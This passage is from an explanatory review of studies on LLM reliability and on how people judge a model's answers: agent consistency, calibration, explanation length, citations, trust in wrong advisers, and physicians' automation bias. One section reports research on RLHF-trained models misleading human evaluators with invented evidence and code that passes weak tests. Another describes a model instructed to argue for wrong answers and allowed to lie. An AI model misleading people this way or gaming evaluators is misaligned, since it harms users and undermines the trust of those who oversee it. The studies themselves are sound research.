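People also gave wrong answers 9% of the time on the 136 original questions that were kept, and the researchers attributed all 50 errors to the people rather than the questions. This slightly understates people's error rate, because the researchers had already removed questions that two or more of the same four people had missed. Twelve of the 18 models got a larger share of single tries right than people did.

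People were not given the 16-try test. Someone with an independent 9.2% chance of error on each try would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. A real person would probably do better, since someone who has understood a question once is likely to get it right again. Still, a large drop from the first column of the results to the last is not unique to machines. The exam is good evidence that leading models have mostly visual blind spots on questions most people can answer in a minute, but it is not evidence that the models are less dependable than a person answering the same questions.

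### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

Inconsistency matters more when the model is an *agent*, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on each of 165 research tasks that involve browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline.

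If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks scores 1, while one that completes every task four times in five scores 0.36. Only the first agent's owner can find out which tasks to give to someone else, because the second agent fails equally often on all of them.

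Consistency was low for all the models, and recent ones were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave consistency scores between 30% and 75%, but the team later corrected a mistake in its consistency calculation, so those figures are no longer safe to use.

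Inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict an agent's behavior. If an agent approves a refund in three of five identical runs, even a person who knows this rate will be right about a single run only 60% of the time. The agents' own confidence was of limited help. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after a task how sure it was that it had succeeded. Newer models were better calibrated, but on the research tasks they were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse. On the customer-service tasks, most models did no better than chance at this.

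These results come from only two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and each was run with a single software set-up. The researchers also used the setting that makes a model's output vary least, when it was available, so agents may be even less consistent in ordinary use. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well.

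According to the post, agents doing high-stakes work without human review would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before any of this stopped mattering. The right threshold depends on the number of cases and how much harm each error does. An agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a month with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors, and if it is inconsistent, testing it on the same requests beforehand won't show which ones it will get wrong.

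## How the length and wording of an explanation change confidence in an answer

When people can't tell from a question whether a model will get it right, they can look for clues in the answer. An explanation may sound sure or unsure, take up one line or several paragraphs, and cite sources or none. Researchers have tested whether these clues help readers pick out wrong answers, and have mostly found that the clues change confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

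### Why fluent language is convincing

People credited a computer with understanding long before any program could write well. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words. It searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept whatever stood between them and produced "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb would have worked too, because the program didn't use the verb's meaning. If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

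Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that people found in the program "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a way to study this kind of interpretation and never meant to invent the chatbot. But in a 1976 passage quoted in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), Weizenbaum recalled being "startled to see how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with the program, even though many of them were in a position to know how it worked.

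Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, trace such mistakes to people's experience of one another. Until recently, long stretches of coherent text came only from people, who also had knowledge and could reason, so people came to treat good language as evidence of good thinking. The two abilities are separate even in the human brain, whose language areas are active when people read or listen to sentences but not when they do arithmetic or reason logically. Some people who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess. But healthy adults have both abilities, so the inference rarely fails in ordinary conversation.

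The models that Mahowald and colleagues assessed had nearly mastered English grammar but reasoned unevenly. Today's models reason much better, so a reader who infers ability from good prose will be wrong less often. But good prose still doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check, because a model can write a wrong answer just as well as a right one.

Another explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which someone reads or understands a statement. Psychologists have found that people often use it to judge whether the statement is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Beyond "Made with AI"* and argue that trusting polished prose used to make some sense, because producing it took education and editing. People can now use a model to produce it with almost no effort, whether or not the content is true.

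### What the model knows and what readers can tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

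The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and others saw answers from GPT-4o mini to trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence. In each group they took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy, then averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. If group *m* contains nₘ of the N answers, the calibration error is

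Σ (nₘ / N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|.

Suppose a model gets five of ten questions right. A reader is 60% confident in four of the answers, two of which are right, and 90% confident in the other six, three of which are right. The reader's confidence exceeds the model's accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 40 in the second, so the reader's calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28. The model is 40% confident in five answers, two of which are right, and 80% confident in the other five, three of which are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

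The *calibration gap* is the difference between these two errors, here 0.18. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's AUC and the reader's. The reader's AUC is 0.5, because half of the answers are right at each level of confidence. The model's is 0.6, so the gap is 0.1.

The results for the default explanations were as follows.

| Answers | Model's calibration error | Readers' calibration error | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
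|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers' AUC was only slightly above chance, while the models' was much higher. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed hardly any of it to readers. Readers who thought they knew a subject well were no better than the rest at telling right answers from wrong ones.

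In these figures, the models' confidence, whatever its source, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the human readers did. That also counts against part of the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi's argument in the Scientific American essay *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, which holds that a model has no way to represent truth and can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with patterns in language. The readers' results do fit the essay's description of "epistemia", the error of taking plausible language for knowledge.

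The evidence that readers trusted the models too much is weaker than the evidence that they were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the model's confidence would vary evenly from low to high, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones readers saw. Someone who knew the first figure and gave every answer 85% confidence would have had a calibration error of 0.22, higher than the readers' own. This objection is weaker for the multiple-choice questions, where the selection lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55% and PaLM 2's from 51% to 50%.

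### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave another 179 people explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. Each explanation began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Long explanations then gave reasons at length, short ones gave them briefly, and the rest gave none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Those without reasons had about nine.

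People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if the difference was real than if there was none. For the difference between short explanations and none, the Bayes factor was more than 100.

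The extra words did not help anyone find the errors. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times more probable if there was no real difference. (Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to whether the model was right.)

To explain this result, Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length itself as a sign of quality. Processing fluency is a poor explanation, because people trusted the nine-word answers least even though they were easier to read than the 115-word ones. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, and good reasons would justify more trust. But if readers had been weighing the reasons, they should have become better at spotting wrong answers, and they didn't.

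### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Stated doubt also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". A possible remedy is to match the wording to the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, Steyvers and colleagues used "not sure" when that confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

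The researchers tested this rule by reanalyzing ratings from the second experiment, not by trying it on new readers. They kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to fit the rule. In these ratings, readers' AUC was between 0.65 and 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for the default explanations, and their calibration error was 0.05 to 0.11 lower. On the trivia questions, readers were now better calibrated than the model.

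The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to test the rule, which makes it look better than it would on new data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, compared with 0.694 for the chosen ones, but this was still higher than with the default explanations. They got similar results from another 81 people, who read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure.

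Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its reasoning worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterward. When researchers told it to explain why it was not sure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

The bigger limit is that matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the model better but did not make their own answers more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with it 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. Participants scored 51% to GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% to PaLM 2's 47%. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on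 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to confidence should help more when people can look the answer up or ask someone else, but the experiment did not test that.

### When a wrong explanation is worse than none

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were false. A group of 16 who read a ChatGPT explanation got 74% right, a group who read ten Wikipedia passages got 73%, and a group with no help got 59%. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages.

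These averages don't show what happened when ChatGPT was wrong. The table separates the claims ChatGPT judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly, including for the groups that never saw its verdicts.

| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People who saw explanations accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts, and would have done better on those claims with no help. Many commented that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the Wikipedia passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong.

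These participants did not quite trust ChatGPT blindly, since they rejected a larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones. But ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, and by these figures over half of the verdicts they rejected were correct. They scored 74%, and would have scored 78% by accepting every verdict. Choosing better which explanations to doubt would have helped them more than simply doubting more often.

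Si and colleagues showed another group two explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false. This group was misled less often, but its overall accuracy was no better than with the Wikipedia passages.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations ought to be a better clue than length, because a reader can check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers added zero, one or five citations to each. Some people got the top Google results for the answer as citations, while others got unrelated links from other participants' questions.

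People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers less when the citations were random rather than relevant, so some participants must have noticed that something was wrong. But people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, about 10%, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address.

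According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust. The main text supports this less directly, because it compares answers without citations only with answers whose random citations people checked. The checked answers averaged 7.55 for trust and the answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference small enough to be chance, so random citations didn't raise trust once people had looked at them. People who checked citations also trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The participants typically finished in 17 minutes, so the study can't show how citations affect trust built over several conversations.

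### Polished falsehoods and AI labels

To isolate the effect of good writing, Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave 81 non-experts true and false summaries that were equally polished. The summaries covered silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and readers rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false versions matched the true ones in length and tone but included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk. Each reader saw one summary with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified.

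| Shown with the text | Average rating of false text | Average rating of true text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) |
| Count of verified claims | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

When the texts had no label, readers rated the false text slightly higher than the true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The researchers conclude that readers relied on fluency and could not tell the two apart. Some readers' comments support this. One reader judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

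The choice of topics (in brackets in the table) makes this result much weaker. Without a label, all the true text was about quantum computing and all the false text was about silk or matcha. With a label, the true text was about silk or matcha and the false text was about quantum computing. If people are simply more reluctant to vouch for a text about quantum computing, that alone would produce all four ratings, and readers might still be able to tell true from false on a single topic. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every combination, and recommend repeating the study with all of them.

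The panel had a large effect, but the researchers had set it to be right every time. When they tested a real system for scoring answers by their supporting evidence, it separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of only 0.535. One reason is that a search can turn up plenty of support for a popular misconception.

Other studies show that labeling a text as AI-generated can change how much people believe it even though the wording stays the same, so fluency isn't the only thing that affects belief. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Altay and Gilardi found that people thought headlines were less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, even if the headlines were true or written by a person. They also cite an experiment on health information that found no significant overall effect from labeling. In a third study, warning people that AI makes mistakes lowered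 their general trust in the system but did not stop them from relying on particular misleading articles.

Like a long explanation, a label that lowers belief in both true and false headlines changes how much people believe without helping them tell true claims from false ones.

### Does training make wrong answers more persuasive?

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its internal confidence warrants. The first is that once a model has given an answer, it produces text that fits that answer. The second is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common stage of training. People rate a model's answers or choose between them, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people favour long and confident explanations, the model will learn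 to write them even when its answers are wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In one task, a small version of Llama-2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, giving them the passage and three minutes for each answer. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs from the models before and after RLHF.

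| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the passage model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one case, a program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%.

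In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the passage task. The code cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The second model scored the answers without access to the passage. The first model therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers sound right.

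Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cut passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in their rerun of the original set-up. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but probably not everything that went wrong in the original experiment.

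Members of the original team defend their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They point out that common training software cuts long texts short, and that human raters in a hurry can't check a long article either. The second point fairly describes how people rate answers, but it doesn't justify training a model on questions it has no way to answer, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

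The programming result holds up better. Although the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. However, the result comes from only ten students, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study's human evaluation. Their corrected model gave fewer wrong answers, but it may have argued more persuasively for the ones it still gave. They accept that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strongly this experiment supports the claim that ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

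## Trust in an adviser that is always wrong

People who can't tell from the wording of an answer whether it is right might still learn to stop following an adviser after it gives a few wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI advisers that were right every time, half the time or never. People learned to distrust the bad advisers if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

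### Five conversations

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Half of the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It falls, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test got this right.

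The participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct". Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one minute in the first experiment.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered two questions the participant had confidently answered correctly and two the participant had confidently got wrong. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one twice, and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

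| Experiment and adviser | Saw the right answers? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

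In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the last question was one the participant was very unsure about. People who are nearly guessing will often change their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at (1 − c)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence was about 20%, which gives a 40% chance. This makes the unhelpful adviser's 61% in the first experiment less striking, but 61% is still well above 40%, and these students had just seen the adviser fail four times. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

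The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not, so differences between groups of students can't easily explain the result. It was also a harder test for the adviser, because the last question was now one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Students who saw the right answers along the way followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. For students who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), so it is not evidence that people trust a bad adviser more than a good one.

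Some students in this experiment got a single line naming an answer instead of a conversation. These hints changed 17% of minds overall, compared with 42% for conversations. But students who saw the right answers also learned which hints to ignore, and the effect of the source's track record was not significantly smaller than in conversations. They may have learned whether the source was usually right without forming a relationship with it.

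### Learning how often an adviser is right, but not when

All the students counted in the 67% figure gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, even though the figure looks like a success for feedback because people relied more on an adviser with a better record. Students with the unhelpful adviser kept the correct answer 79% of the time. Both groups had learned from feedback how often their adviser was right, but neither could have known that the fifth conversation would be different for the helpful adviser.

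An adviser's good record can make its next error more harmful. After four good answers that were confirmed as correct, students switched to the wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% when the four good answers were not confirmed. People who use a current model for work it nearly always gets right see the same kind of record, and may be least prepared for its occasional failure.

This comparison also complicates Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in LLMs starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. They did not test the difference between 67% and 38%, but by a rough calculation it is about three standard errors, so confirmed success probably raised trust. In the first two experiments, advisers with no record were already so persuasive that trust had little room to rise.

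Experience still corrected expectations only when people learned the truth in time. The people who chose 60 times between a human and the simulated AI "Morgan" saw each result immediately, and experience corrected their expectations too, moving them much closer to Morgan's real success rate. Jones and colleagues point out that people who take advice about money, diet or a career may wait a long time for a result, and that many other things could have caused it. Some historical and personal questions never get a clear answer.

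### Why people learned nothing without feedback

Jones and colleagues review earlier studies which found that people can sometimes recognize a poor adviser without being told the answers. People can compare the advice with what they already know. In one study, people estimated the years of historical events, and an answer of 1450 for the US Constitution would have shown them that the adviser was unreliable.

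The new experiments blocked that second method. Suppose someone is right about 90% of the things they feel sure of. On questions with two options, an adviser that is always right will disagree with them 10% of the time, and one that is always wrong will disagree 90% of the time, so the bad adviser soon looks suspicious. In the experiments, the researchers instead chose two of the participant's confident right answers and two confident wrong ones, so each adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, participants could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments.

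The finding is therefore narrower than the title suggests. It applies to subjects where people's confidence in a belief doesn't indicate whether it is true, such as puzzles with counterintuitive answers. An assistant that was always wrong about things its users knew well would probably lose their trust even if no one corrected it.

The adviser's arguments gave students some indication of whether its answer was right. In the third experiment, when students received no feedback and the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They rejected about half of the wrong answers, yet in the last conversation they trusted the unhelpful adviser as much as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

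### When the truth had an advantage

To find out when true claims are more persuasive than false ones, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. LLMs that disagreed with a participant succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% when they argued for the wrong one. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

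Nearly all of this came from people who were confident and right, and who became harder to talk out of their answer. But people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, and in those cases the truth had almost no advantage. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The advantage also disappeared with one-line hints. Among students who never saw the right answers, those who disagreed with one of the first four hints changed their minds 25% of the time when the hint was true and 32% of the time when it was false. A conversation gives people a chance to find the flaws in a bad argument. An LLM may also argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which for these questions was usually the right one.

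### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its participants were adults recruited online instead of students, and all of them saw the right answers. Across all five conversations, they ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, counting conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser and participant disagreed in the first conversation, the participant ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

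This doesn't mean that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 thought they were talking to an AI, but so did 53% of those who talked to a human. Those who mistook the human for an AI were about as easy to persuade as those who guessed correctly.

GPT-5 was probably just better at arguing than the human advisers, who were other participants assigned a random answer to defend, often on a subject they knew little about. Even when that answer was right, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed, for example, that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long, and length alone can raise people's confidence in an answer. People might well have trusted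 an expert, such as a physics teacher, more than either GPT-5 or these participants.

### How far the results reach

Every group in the fourth experiment got feedback, so the evidence that people don't learn without it comes entirely from psychology students at one university. Participants earned no money for correct answers, and each had only five conversations, all in one sitting. People with money at stake, or months of experience with the same assistant, might do better.

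The instruction to argue also matters. An ordinary assistant that gets a physics question wrong may back down when a user objects. Even GPT-4.5, which was instructed never to change its position, sometimes did. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5 rather than day 9, it abandoned the wrong answer in 54% of conversations. The experiments therefore show how persuasive an LLM can be when it is instructed to defend an error, which is closer to the behaviour of a system set up to mislead users. Participants were bad at recognizing that the errors were deliberate. After the first experiment, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the unhelpful adviser's errors.

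### Who checks the answer

Outside an experiment, people can check an answer themselves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who generally trusted chatbots more checked less. Participants were no more likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so an ability to sense errors did not prompt them to check.

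Participants were less likely to accept an answer, correct or not, if they rated the question as hard for a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people underestimated the chatbot and rejected correct answers as a result. But participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have rejected an answer and then decided that the question was hard.

Checking ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were common misleading results from web searches. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal was responsible for the most deaths, the chatbot sometimes named a mosquito instead of a tigress from the Indian subcontinent. Someone who found one page that agreed with the chatbot could easily stop searching. A quick search would presumably help more on easier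 questions.

Half of the participants used a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Jones and colleagues had found that their LLM advisers succeeded more often when they flattered people early in the conversation, which suggested that warmth might matter. Warmth made no detectable difference to how often people checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version (p = 0.030).

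Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot, and the estimates for right and wrong answers were nearly the same. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the result for right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analyzed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

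### Physicians and planted errors

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with real experts, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

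| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors reduced correct top diagnoses on the other three from about 90% to about 62%. The physicians would then still have got most of the cases with planted errors right, which is better than if they had trusted the advice blindly, but the drop in accuracy would be serious for patients.

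The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A physician who ignored every recommendation would have missed that benefit too. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that the course was not enough.

A physician treating a real patient often has to act before anyone knows the right diagnosis. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a partial substitute for that missing feedback. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how accurate three other LLMs judged the recommendation to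 be. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light probably had more effect than the overall accuracy figure, because only the traffic light could flag particular cases, but the trial tested the two together. The traffic light may also work less well on errors that nobody planted. Other LLMs have a good chance of spotting a mistake inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation, but they may miss one that they share. On the exam of easy questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same version of one puzzle, and an error like that could get a green light.

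## Predicting errors on simple codes from how a model was trained

Different LLMs can share a weakness because companies train them in much the same way, mainly to predict the next word in Internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what problem this training prepares a model to solve, predicted where that preparation should cause errors on other tasks, and then tested models on those tasks. (*Autoregression* here means predicting each word from the words before it.)

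Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later. Scrub jays depend much less on buried seeds, so biologists would expect nutcrackers to remember places better, and experiments have found that they do.

### Why likely answers should be easier

Giving a model an input amounts to asking it for the most probable output. By Bayes' rule,

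P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor on the right-hand side measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common that output is in general. Only one message fits a coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and it shouldn't matter how common the correct message is. But a model learns the first factor from examples and never gets it exactly right, so the second can still affect the answer.

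For example, when GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the model estimates a 90% chance that "chanted" would produce the coded text and a 5% chance that "changed" would, but the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as common. Multiplying each chance by the sentence's relative frequency gives a score of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "changed", so the model chooses the wrong word. With a perfect estimate, "changed" would score zero however common the sentence was.

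McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. They should also do worse on rare tasks, because they have seen too few examples to estimate the first factor well. Unlikely inputs should also reduce accuracy, but less, because neural networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble familiar ones. All three predictions imply that one task is harder for a model than another, not that the model can't do the harder one.

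### The same word in two codes

The main test used *shift ciphers*, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The word "lamp" becomes "ynzc" with a shift of 13 and "xmyb" with a shift of 12. Decoding either one means numbering the letters from 1 to 26, subtracting the shift, and adding 26 if the result is below 1.

| Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 | Decoded letter |
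|---|---|---|
| y: 25 − 13 = 12 | x: 24 − 12 = 12 | l |
| n: 14 − 13 = 1 | m: 13 − 12 = 1 | a |
| z: 26 − 13 = 13 | y: 25 − 12 = 13 | m |
| c: 3 − 13 + 26 = 16 | b: 2 − 12 + 26 = 16 | p |

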